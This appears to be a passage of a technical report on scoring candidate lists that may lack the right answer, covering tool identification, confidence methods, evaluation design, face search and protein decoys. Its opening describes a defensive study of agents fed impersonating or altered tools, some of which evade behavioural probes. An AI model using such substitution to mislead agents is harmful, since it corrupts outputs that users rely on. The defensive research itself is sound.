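Tool retrieval is closer to strict selection, because an AI agent usually can't replace a missing tool from memory. Choosing a tool by its description is unreliable, since a different tool can copy the description of a trusted one. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies tools by their behavior instead. When someone approves a tool, the system records its responses to a set of test inputs. Later, it sends a random selection of those inputs to every candidate, measures how far each candidate's responses differ from the record on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses the closest match.

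Chen and colleagues prove how many test inputs this takes. Suppose there are N candidates and each wrong tool's average distance from the record exceeds the right tool's by at least γ. Choosing the closest match is then correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of inputs m satisfies

$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

With nine candidates, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, 48 inputs are enough, and doubling the number of candidates adds only about six. But the theorem applies only when the right tool is among the candidates. Otherwise, the closest match is wrong however many inputs the system uses.

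ProbeID therefore also rejects any tool whose distance exceeds a limit. This is possible because the recorded responses give its score a zero point, unlike a softmax. A distance of zero means the responses match the record, whatever other tools are on the list.

Chen and colleagues tested this limit by replacing the right tool with an altered version. For eight tools, at least some test inputs could reveal the change. An exact-match version of ProbeID accepted the replacement in 15.4% of trials with 8 inputs, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64 or more. For two other tools, no recorded input triggered the changed behavior, so ProbeID accepted the replacement every time.

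The same weakness appeared when an agent used the altered tools. Wrong tool outputs affected 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs didn't reveal the change. The benchmark's task success rate was 100% in every condition, so it didn't reflect the wrong outputs.

A distance limit can also reject legitimate updates. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses without changing version numbers, and Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice. After a legitimate change, someone has to record new responses before the system accepts the tool again.

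## Trials of scorers that can answer none of these

ProbeID can reject every tool on a list because a distance of zero has a fixed meaning. Most scorers have no such reference point, and researchers have tried four ways of adding one.

| Method | Effect when every candidate is bad | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None option in the prompt | Probability moves to an extra letter | A longer prompt |
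| Null state in a probability model | Weak evidence adds up under an extra state | Labelled questions, some with lists that omit the right answer |
| Acceptability threshold | Every score falls below a fixed point | Judgments from people who could reject every response |
| Generated distractors | Candidates score no better than invented alternatives | Extra model calls for every question |

A warning from any of these methods may mean that the list omits the right answer, or only that the question is hard. A new search helps only in the first case.

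### Why a catch-all can get too little weight

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) that people find it hard to give a catch-all option enough weight. They gave experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven branches, including insufficient battery charge, a defective fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another saw a tree with three branches missing.

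Causes from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by as much as the first group gave to those branches, but it grew by less. Suppose the three missing branches cover 30 failures and "all other problems" covers 10. "All other problems" should then rise to 40. If people raise it only to 20, they spread the other 20 failures over the branches they can still see, which makes those branches look more likely than they are.

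Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which causes belong in which branch (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). To separate these explanations, the researchers varied the cover story's credibility and observed which causes people could think of themselves.

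Availability and credibility have plausible counterparts in AI systems. A model that never produced the right answer while sampling may not produce it while scoring either, and a neat list of four options looks like an exam question, where the list is complete. Experiments on mechanics aren't evidence about language models, but some models showed the same pattern in the video tests described earlier. The none option's probability usually stayed near zero after researchers deleted the right answer, so adding a catch-all doesn't ensure that it gets enough probability.

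### A none option over the model's own samples

Those video tests used options written by people. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) added a none option to answers that the model had sampled itself. They had noticed two problems with asking a model to pick the best of its own answers. If several are right, they split the probability, which lowers the top answer's score for a reason unrelated to doubt. The model must also pick an answer even when all of them are wrong.

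Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested the method on five newer models:

1. Sample four answers to the question and discard duplicates.
2. Present them as a lettered list, with "None of the above" as the last option, and ask for the best letter.
3. Return the most probable of the sampled answers, even if the none option is more probable.
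4. Use the none option's probability as a measure of doubt, so that a lower probability means higher confidence.

The none option can never be selected, so it has little effect on which answer the system returns. In one example, GPT-4.1 was sampled repeatedly on which state grows the most peaches, and it answered California three times and Georgia once. California is correct, and the none option got a probability of only about 0.001.

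The table gives averages over three sets of questions, which cover common misconceptions, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. The last column shows the results of asking a yes/no question about each candidate separately and returning the candidate with the highest probability of "yes".

| Model | Accuracy without / with none option | AUROC, chosen letter's score | AUROC, none option | AUROC, separate yes/no |
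|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% / 60.4% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.4% / 56.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.4% / 47.8% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.7% / 37.6% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 31.0% / 30.1% | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The none option raised AUROC in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, from an average of 0.53 to 0.60. The separate yes/no questions did better, averaging 0.64 without needing a none option. Kapikiran and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which picks an answer from the list and then asks a yes/no question about that answer alone. Its AUROC also averaged 0.64. Subtracting the none option's probability raised this to 0.66, so the none option helped this better score much less than it helped the poor one.

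The 2023 results were similar but stronger. On the misconception questions, the none option raised the AUROC of Google's PaLM-2 from 0.53 to 0.73, and using separate yes/no questions gave 0.74. On summaries of Reddit posts, the none option raised it only from 0.47 to 0.50, which is chance level. "None of the above" has a clearer meaning for factual answers than for summaries, because most summaries are partly good.

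These figures measure whether the score predicts a wrong answer, not whether it detects that the right answer is missing. Neither study reports how often the four samples included a right answer, so the none option may just reflect how hard the question is.

Neither study set a threshold for rejecting lists, but the AUROC allows a rough estimate of how many right answers one would reject. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 80% of wrong answers also rejects about 69% of right ones at an AUROC of 0.60, and about 60% at 0.66.

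Every model in these tests scored its own answers, so the results don't show how a scorer would handle another model's candidates. The benefit was 12 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and zero for gpt-oss-120b, so a designer who changes models would have to test the method again.

A related idea, showing the scorer the other candidates, has had mixed results. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models were better at judging a proposed answer after seeing several of their own samples. In the newer tests, adding the other candidates to the yes/no question made no difference on average. It can also make overconfidence worse. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on factual questions with one right answer each. The model was right 48% of the time, but its average probability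 of "yes" was 79% when it saw only its own answer and 88% when it also saw other candidates.

### A null state that collects doubt

A none option relies on the model to give it a sensible probability. In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) instead calculate this probability outside the model, from the model's stated confidence. They ask the model each maths problem five times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident, and each time it gives an answer and a confidence. A fitted curve first corrects for the instructions, since the same stated percentage may mean more after a cautious prompt than after a confident one.

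The method then gives a weight to each distinct answer and to a null state, which stands for "the right answer isn't among these". Let k be the number of distinct answers and $q_\ell$ the corrected confidence of reply ℓ. The weight of answer a is

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\eta}{k+1} + \sum_{\ell\,:\,a_\ell = a} w_\ell\, q_\ell,$$

and the weight of the null state is

$$\alpha(\varnothing) = \frac{\eta}{k+1} + \beta_0 + \gamma \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,(1-q_\ell).$$

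Each reply adds its confidence to the weight of its answer and its doubt to the weight of the null state. The constants η and β₀ set the starting weights, $w_\ell$ is the reliability of instruction $\ell$, and γ controls how heavily doubt counts. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities, which are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one).

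For example, let η = 0.3 and β₀ = 0.2, and set every $w_\ell$ and γ to 1. Suppose three replies give 42, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two give 45, with confidences of 0.4 and 0.2. Then 42 has a weight of 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5, and 45 has a weight of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The doubts add up to 2.0, so the null state has a weight of 0.1 + 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.3. Dividing each weight by the total of 5.5 gives the first row of this table.

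| Replies | P(42) | P(45) | P(null) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7; 45 at 0.4, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 42 at 0.3, 0.2, 0.1; 45 at 0.2, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 45 at 0.9, five times | – | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The first two rows have the same votes, but lower confidence moves most of the probability to the null state. In the third row, the model repeats the answer 45 with high confidence. The null state gets 0.15 whether that answer is right or wrong, so the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently and confidently.

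Xu and colleagues fit the constants on problems with known answers. The correct outcome is the right answer if any reply gave it, and the null state otherwise, so problems where every reply was wrong also inform the fit. The method always returns one of the generated answers, even when the null state has the highest probability. A final calibration step turns the returned answer's probability into an estimate of how often such answers are right.

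The ablation compares simpler versions of the method, but all of them keep the null state, so it doesn't show how much the null state contributes. The most useful comparison is with a version that counts votes and ignores stated confidence, so that doubt adds nothing to the null state. Across three models and three sets of maths problems, using stated confidence improved the ranking slightly, raising AUROC from 0.817 to 0.827, but didn't improve calibration. The average calibration error was 0.039 for the full method and 0.038 for the vote-counting version.

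Most of the calibration comes from the final step. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, removing that step raised the calibration error from 0.028 to 0.428. The model was right on 89% of these problems, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.11 of that error, and most of the raw probabilities must have been far too low. Much of the missing probability was probably in the null state, so the null state's probability shouldn't be read directly as the chance that the list omits the right answer.

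The null state's average probability was higher for lists that omitted the right answer than for correct predictions. That is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out lists where the right answer was present and the method chose a wrong one. If the null state's probability is just as high for those lists, it reflects how difficult a list is rather than whether the right answer is missing.

Xu and colleagues didn't test abstention, so we don't know how many good lists DirEAG would reject. Its unusual instructions also change the answers themselves, often making them less accurate. A plain vote over five ordinary samples was more accurate in six of the nine cases. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of harder problems, where the vote was right 56% of the time and DirEAG 45%. For Mistral-7B, DirEAG was more accurate on all three sets.

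They fitted the constants separately for each model and dataset and didn't try them on a different model. The constants correct for how one model reports confidence, so they would probably need refitting if the generator changed.

### Rewards with a zero point

To give reward scores a zero point, Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the people who label the data reject every response. The probability of choosing response i is then

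$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}},$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward. The 1 in the denominator represents rejection, whose reward is always 0. A response with a reward of 1 would beat rejection 73% of the time, and one with a reward of −1 would beat it 27% of the time. Any response above 0 counts as acceptable.

Such data may already exist. Rho and Lee point out that HelpSteer2-Preference, a public preference dataset, includes the label "Neither response is valid", but its creators removed the examples with that label before training.

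They also warn against balancing the training data so that rejections are as common as other choices. Suppose people reject both responses 10% of the time and choose each response 45% of the time. Resampling the data so that each outcome makes up a third would lower every reward by about 1.5, according to the formula for the resulting bias. A response with a true reward of 1 would then score −0.5 and count as unacceptable.

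The experiments used a very small language model (270 million parameters) to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier with added noise stood in for human judges, so "acceptable" meant positive in tone, which is much easier to judge than correctness.

The zero point alone gave little protection. With 32 samples per prompt, the reward model approved 54% of the unacceptable winning responses. The number of these false approvals rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, another instance of the winner's curse.

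Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. They first look for hard prompts, on which fewer than 5% of responses seem to be acceptable according to the reward model. Let F(r) be the share of responses to these prompts that score r or less. The threshold for N samples, $\tau_N$, satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0).$$

The best of N responses to a hard prompt then has the same chance of approval as a single response had with a threshold of 0. Suppose F(0) is 0.95, so a single response passes 5% of the time. Without the correction, at least one of 16 responses would pass 56% of the time. To bring this back to 5%, the threshold must be high enough that only about 0.3% of single responses exceed it. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32.

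This correction is incomplete because it relies on the reward model to identify the hard prompts. If the reward model wrongly accepts many bad responses to a prompt, that prompt won't count as hard, so the calibration will leave out the cases where the reward model is most misleading.

The sampler draws responses in batches and returns the best one so far as soon as it passes the threshold. A strict version uses the rising thresholds, and a fast version always uses a threshold of 0. The table shows results for up to two batches of 16.

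| Method | Unacceptable winners approved | Acceptable winners rejected | Approved winners that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 54.1% | 4.6% | 88.0% |
| Batches, rising threshold | 15.8% | 34.3% | 94.3% |
| Batches, threshold 0 | 54.0% | 4.6% | 87.0% |

The strict version cut false approvals by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it rejected 548 acceptable responses instead of 74, or about three more good responses withheld for every additional bad one stopped. That may be worthwhile for a medical chatbot that can hand over to a human, but not for a tool that suggests film reviews. The fast version took 23% less time than drawing all 32 samples and gave no extra protection against bad lists.

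This method comes closest to testing whether the list contains an acceptable response, since people's rejections apply to the whole list. But the published error rates cover only the winning response, so they don't separate false approvals on lists with no acceptable response from those on lists where the reward model scored a bad response above an acceptable one.

If the generator changes, the reward still applies in principle, because it is based on a prompt and a response, whichever model wrote the response. It may be inaccurate, though, on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. An engineer would have to recalculate the rising thresholds, because they depend on the spread of scores for one generator. Rho and Lee tested neither kind of change.

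### Distractors that expose a guess

A model's stated confidence can be high for every answer in its prompt. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, meaning that the model rates a claim as more credible simply because it appears in the prompt. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

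Their method, DINCO, uses this inconsistency to measure ignorance. The model first answers the question, then generates alternative answers, called distractors. It rates each one in a separate prompt, because a model that saw them all together could make the numbers add up without knowing anything. The method then divides the main answer's confidence by the total for all the answers, but only if that total is above 1:

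$$\text{adjusted confidence} = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0)+\sum_i u_i\, f(c_i)\right)}.$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the main answer, $f(c_i)$ is the confidence in distractor i, and $u_i$ reduces the weight of distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. If the birth years 1980, 1985 and 1990 each get 60% confidence, the total is 1.8, and dividing by it lowers each year's confidence to 33%.

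The limit of 1 keeps any doubt the model expresses. In the earlier example, the stated values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 add up to 0.40. Ordinary rescaling raises the first to 0.50, but this rule leaves it at 0.20. Wang and Stengel-Eskin included the limit for lists that contain no answer the model believes.

In a test of the idea on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, the total confidence over ten answers tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong, although it was close to zero for some wrong answers. The full method averages the adjusted confidence with vote share. The table compares it with a plain yes/no probability for the main answer.

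| Model and questions | Calibration error, yes/no | Calibration error, DINCO | AUROC, yes/no | AUROC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trivia | 0.189 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4.1, hard short facts | 0.547 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard short facts | 0.409 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.762 |

With five distractors and five samples, DINCO took 32% more computation than a vote over ten samples. On Qwen3-8B, it was better calibrated than a vote over 100 samples. DINCO works less well without access to the model's token probabilities. In that setting, its calibration error on GPT-4.1 was 0.161 and its AUROC was 0.605, lower than the 0.644 AUROC of the plain yes/no probability.

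DINCO detects when a model would accept almost any answer, which is different from detecting that the right answer is missing. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to a misconception and close to zero to every alternative. These confidences add up to about 1, so the adjusted confidence stays near 95%, even if one of the alternatives is right.

The method can also lower confidence in right answers when a question has several. Wang, Ni and colleagues give the example of an over-the-counter drug for a headache. In 20 samples, a model answered acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, so 18 answers were right, but the vote share for acetaminophen was only 0.3. In their tests of Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on questions with six, while average vote share fell from 51% to 36%. A threshold on vote share would therefore have rejected more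 answers on the questions where the model did best.

Their solution is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers, which is right when several plausible answers are all correct. DINCO instead divides by a total, which is right when at most one answer can be correct. It tries to tell these cases apart with a separate model that checks whether two answers contradict each other. Removing this check from the distractor step raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error on trivia from 0.171 to 0.358.

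Of the four methods, distractors have the best evidence of working across models. DINCO needs no labelled data, so it needs no refitting, and it had a lower calibration error than the plain yes/no probability for all six models in the main short-answer tests. But each model wrote its own answers and distractors, so this doesn't show that one model could reliably check another's answers.

### When both answers in a pair are wrong

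Comparing candidates in pairs can reveal differences that are missed when each is scored separately. *$V_1$* (2026) gives an example with 16 programs, four of them correct. When a model scored each program separately, it gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, including nine incorrect ones. It picked one of those nine, a program that looked correct but was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the programs in pairs, it ranked a correct one first.

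That strength doesn't help when both programs are wrong, because one can still be better than the other. Allowing ties isn't enough either, since two answers would tie whether they were equally good or equally bad. The tournament that Guan and Du tested breaks ties at random, so it doesn't use them as a possible warning that both answers are wrong.

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* gives its verifier a clearer choice, with a prompt explaining that the solutions reach different answers, so at most one is right and all may be wrong. The verifier has to find the first step where the solutions disagree and explain which version the problem supports, but it can reject every solution. The simpler verifier in the comparison can also reject every solution, so comparing the two can't show how much that option helps.

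A direct test would give the verifier only pairs of wrong answers and count how often it rejects both. Such tests seem rare. Until there are more, a safer design is what Kapikiran and colleagues call a hybrid, which chooses an answer by comparison and then judges it on its own. In their experiments, replacing the comparison score with a separate yes/no judgment of the same answer raised the average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.64.

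## How evaluations detect or hide missing answers

An evaluation must include candidate lists that omit the right answer, and count them in its results, to show how a scorer handles them. Suppose an auditor gives a system 1,000 questions with known answers. The candidate list contains a right answer for 700 of them, and the system returns a right answer for 630. Its mean confidence is 0.88 both on those 700 questions and on the other 300.

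| Questions counted | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 with a right answer in the set | 90% | 0.88 | 2 points too low |
| 300 without one | 0% | 0.88 | 88 points too high |
| All 1,000 | 63% | 0.88 | 25 points too high |

Of the 370 errors, 300 are omissions and 70 are selection errors, so even a perfect scorer would raise accuracy only to 70%. A team that published only the top row would report conditional confidence correctly, and its system would appear slightly underconfident.

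The top row would also make a better system look worse. If the system gave every answer a confidence of 0.63, its average confidence would be exactly right over all 1,000 questions but would look 27 points too low on the 700.

Withholding answers below a confidence threshold might not help. If confidence has the same distribution for candidate sets with and without a right answer, any threshold withholds the same share of answers from each group. If 30% of the sets had no right answer, 30% of the remaining answers would still come from such sets.

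### Which questions to count

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a model to reconstruct another model's reasoning from a question and its answer. This inverse model can also score samples by how probable their written reasoning is given the answer it reached. Korman tested it on 32 samples per question from a small model, using GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers into an expression that equals a target.

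The published accuracies cover only "mixed" questions, whose samples include both right and wrong answers. Korman leaves out the rest on the grounds that every selector scores the same on them. The paper also gives candidate recall, which allows a rough estimate of accuracy on all questions.

| Scorer | Countdown, mixed | Countdown, all (estimate) | GSM8K, mixed | GSM8K, all (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
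| Inverse model | 96.9% | 89% | 76.5% | 86% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 74% | 75.4% | 85% |

For Countdown, the estimate starts from 5,000 test puzzles and a recall of 91%. On those figures, about 450 puzzles have no right answers among their samples, 3,483 have both right and wrong ones, and about 1,070 have only right ones. Korman also reports recall of 88% and 90% for the same model, and using those values would lower the inverse model's 89% by up to three points.

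Counting only mixed questions excludes both the easiest questions and the impossible ones, which made the inverse model look better on Countdown and worse on GSM8K. On Countdown, it also excludes most of the inverse model's remaining errors, which were about 450 omissions and about 110 selection errors.

Korman's exclusions are valid for comparing selectors that must each pick one answer from the same pools. Including the excluded questions wouldn't change which selector scores highest and would only shrink the gap between their scores. The results aren't a valid estimate of how often a user gets a right answer. They also don't suit comparisons between generators or pool sizes, since a question whose first eight samples are all wrong may have a mixed pool after 32. If selectors can abstain, they no longer all score the same on the all-wrong pools, where abstaining helps most.

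The same problem affects measures of how many samples a method needs. Korman tested a rule that stops sampling once an answer's score passes a threshold. On mixed Countdown puzzles, it reached 96.2% accuracy with about four samples per puzzle. If every possible sample is wrong, the rule either accepts a wrong answer or uses its whole sampling budget, and those figures don't show either outcome.

Selecting questions by outcome distorts calibration too. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, compared two saved versions of a model on questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. Exactly half of the answers to such questions are right, whatever the versions' overall accuracy, so well-calibrated confidences can look badly calibrated. Their correction replaces the two confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$ with

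$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{Z} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1).$$

Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.86 and 0.14. The corresponding correction in the audit divides unconditional confidence by candidate recall before comparing it with accuracy on the 700 questions. This raises the confidence from 0.63 to 0.90, which matches the accuracy on those questions.

Results over all questions can also hide failures. On one trivia set, a model's probability for its own answer had an AUROC of 0.886, almost equal to the 0.890 of a confidence estimator trained on the versions under test. On the questions where the versions differed, the AUROCs were 0.760 and 0.825, respectively. Even confidences copied from an earlier version of the model scored above 0.8 over all questions, because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for another, but they were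 no better than chance on the questions where the versions differed.

A confidence score could do well in an omission test by being lower for hard questions rather than for lists that omit the right answer. Running each question twice, once with the right answer in the list and once without it, removes that advantage.

### Searching for people who aren't in the database

Face search has the same structure as the systems in this report. The software compares a photo with a database of faces, called a gallery, and ranks the most similar ones. Someone always ranks first, even if the person in the photo isn't in the gallery.

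Since 2002, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition with searches for people who aren't in the gallery, the set of enrolled photos being searched. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, ran about 154,000 searches for people in the gallery and 331,000 for people who weren't in their main test of police photos. They complain that too many academic benchmarks include only searches for people in the gallery. Such benchmarks suit a few applications, such as checking passengers on a cruise ship that has enrolled everyone on board.

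Some evaluations report two error rates with separate denominators. The false negative rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone above the threshold. NPL (2025), a report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, also separates the two rates this way.

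A score threshold that rejects searches for absent people also makes an algorithm miss more people who are in the gallery. In a gallery of 12 million people, one Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold that let through one in a thousand searches for absent people, it missed the right person 15.8% of the time. The best algorithm under the same limit missed 10.7%. In many of these misses, the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold. A benchmark that only checked who ranked first would have counted those searches as successes.

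The threshold fails to reject close lookalikes. When the gallery held only one identical twin and researchers searched for the other, five leading algorithms returned the wrong twin in at least 99% of cases. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lists "there is a mate in the database", meaning an image of the person being searched for, among the conditions for a successful search.

Many systems leave the final decision to a person. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people make this decision with real Australian passport photos. Participants saw one photo and the eight candidates that the software ranked as most similar. The right person was on half of the lists, and participants could answer that nobody matched.

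| Group | People tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The examiners chose a wrong person less often than the other groups did, whether or not the right person was on the list. They overlooked the right person about as often as the other groups. Years in the job made no measurable difference.

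White and colleagues suggest that lists without the right person were hard because the software had searched more than a million photos for lookalikes. A larger search finds more convincing wrong candidates, much as a larger pool of samples gives a verifier more chances to make a mistake. In real passport checks, unlike in the test, a true match is almost always absent, because by one estimate only about one application in 400 is fraudulent. Reviewers who rarely see a match may miss more of them.

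Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, left the right person off every list. They showed 149 online participants three lookalikes in each of two tasks, with a "none of them" option. In the task that displayed confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random, 74% picked somebody, and in the other task 57% did. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but their final choices were spread evenly over the three. The participants were untrained, and most did badly on an attention check, so these rates are weak evidence about professionals. Still, adding a human reviewer and a "none" button doesn't reliably prevent wrong picks when the right answer is missing.

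In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) used the paired design. They searched for each person twice, once with that person's other photos in the gallery and once without them. They looked at where the top-ranked person's remaining photos appeared in the ranking. If the top match is right, those photos should also rank near the top. A wrong match may have ranked first because of a similar beard or lighting, which that person's other photos may not share.

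For clear photos, when the top two results were different photos of the same person, the search included the right person about 85% of the time. That figure depends on the test's even split between searches with and without the right person, so it isn't the probability that a match in police work is right. The method also needs a good matcher, since the pattern disappeared with an older one when photos were blurred or otherwise degraded.

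### Decoys in protein identification

Protein researchers look for false matches by adding candidates they know are wrong. A mass spectrometer breaks up peptides (short pieces of protein) and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. Software compares each spectrum with a database of peptides and reports the best match. It can report a match even when the peptide that produced the spectrum isn't in the database.

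In target–decoy search, the database contains real peptides (targets) and artificial ones (decoys), which researchers usually make by shuffling or reversing the real sequences. *Query Mix-Max Method for FDR Estimation Supported by Entrapment Queries* (2025) explains that the number of decoy matches above a cutoff indicates how many target matches are false. Suppose 5,000 spectra match targets above the cutoff and 50 match decoys. If a wrong match is equally likely to be to a target or a decoy, about 50 of the 5,000 target matches are wrong, an estimated error rate of 1%.

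This error rate is the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported matches that are wrong. The actual share varies between experiments, and nobody can observe it directly. According to *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* (2025), the basic procedure provably controls the expected share under reasonable assumptions, but many laboratories use variants that may not. For example, most train a classifier to rerank the matches, which can compromise the guarantee. One possible cause is that a classifier trained on decoys learns to recognise them better than it recognises other wrong matches.

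Researchers therefore test the estimates with entrapment. They add real sequences from a species that isn't in the sample, and the software treats them as ordinary targets. Any match to one of them is known to be wrong. If the software reports an error rate of 1% and the entrapment matches imply 4%, its estimate is too low.

Counting only the matches to foreign sequences in an entrapment test gives a lower bound on the number of wrong matches. If foreign sequences make up half of the targets, about half of the wrong matches land on them, and the count misses the rest. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) criticises earlier studies for using such lower bounds as evidence that a tool works. A lower bound above 1% shows that a tool has exceeded its 1% error limit, but a tool with a lower bound below 1% may still have exceeded it. The paper adds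 that a better statistical framework has revealed failures in many leading tools.

*Benchmarking Software for DDA-PASEF Immunopeptidomics* (2025) used sequences from the plant *Arabidopsis* to test the tools and found no sign that they were scoring their own decoys unfairly low. At the same 1% cutoff, every tool identified more peptides with errors estimated from the plant sequences than with errors estimated from its own decoys.

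### What language-model tests could borrow

Separate error rates for present and absent answers would transfer easily to retrieval and best-of-n sampling, as would the paired design. For a retrieval system, a tester could remove every document that contains the answer and run the search again. The retriever would then fill the list with the next-best documents, as a face search does when the right person isn't in the gallery. For best-of-n sampling, the tester could replace the right samples with more wrong ones. Both methods keep the list the same length, so the scorer can't use a shorter list to detect that the answer is missing.

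Decoys are harder to transfer because the scorer must accept them as often as it accepts the system's natural mistakes. Shuffling a peptide keeps its length and composition, but no similar method exists for making wrong answers. A wrong answer written for the test may be much easier to reject than one the generator produces on its own, just as the decision models rejected random passages far more often than plausible ones. The decoy count would then underestimate the number of false answers. A tester could check for this by comparing how often the scorer accepts decoys and natural errors on questions with known answers.

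Decoys also provide an error estimate only for a large batch of answers. This could be useful to a company that processes thousands of similar queries a day, but a user with one question would learn little from it.

Neither field solves the main problem with deletion tests, which is that language models mostly omit answers they don't know. People missing from a police gallery, by contrast, don't necessarily have faces that are hard to recognise. A report on a language model should therefore give separate results for answers the model omitted and answers the testers deleted.

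### Tests that reward guessing

A scorer that detects omissions may still gain nothing on a standard benchmark. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models learn to guess because most tests reward it. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a system is certain that its list lacks the right answer, both choices earn zero, so it has no reason to abstain.

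"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its grading guide could still score a fair answer with invented details above "I don't know". Withholding credit for "I don't know" also encourages guessing in systems that search for documents, since a guess after a failed search may still earn a point.

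They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of one point, and a target of 90% means a penalty of nine. Without a stated target, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some penalty. With one, the best policy is always to answer when p exceeds t. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with different targets.

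Suppose the audited system gains a detector that withholds answers for 180 of the 300 sets with an omission. It also withholds answers for 70 of the 700 sets without an omission, including 56 that the system would have answered correctly. Right answers fall from 630 to 574, and wrong answers fall from 370 to 176. Under ordinary grading, accuracy falls from 63% to 57.4%, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the score rises from 260 to 398. The detector improves the score for any confidence target above about 22%.

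The proof describes a test-taker that maximises its score. It doesn't show how much of current models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Announcing a penalty may not change behavior by itself, since the models that Kim and Jung tested barely responded to different penalties. There is a stronger case for changing the scoring to influence developers, who choose what to train for and which version to release.

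### A full report

A penalty still combines omissions and selection errors in a single score, so a developer can't tell from it whether to improve the generator or the scorer. The next table gives the figures needed to separate the two kinds of error. The confidence values for the system with the detector are chosen to average 0.63 over all questions.

| Measurement | Original system | With the detector |
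|---|---|---|
| Candidate recall | 70% | 70% |
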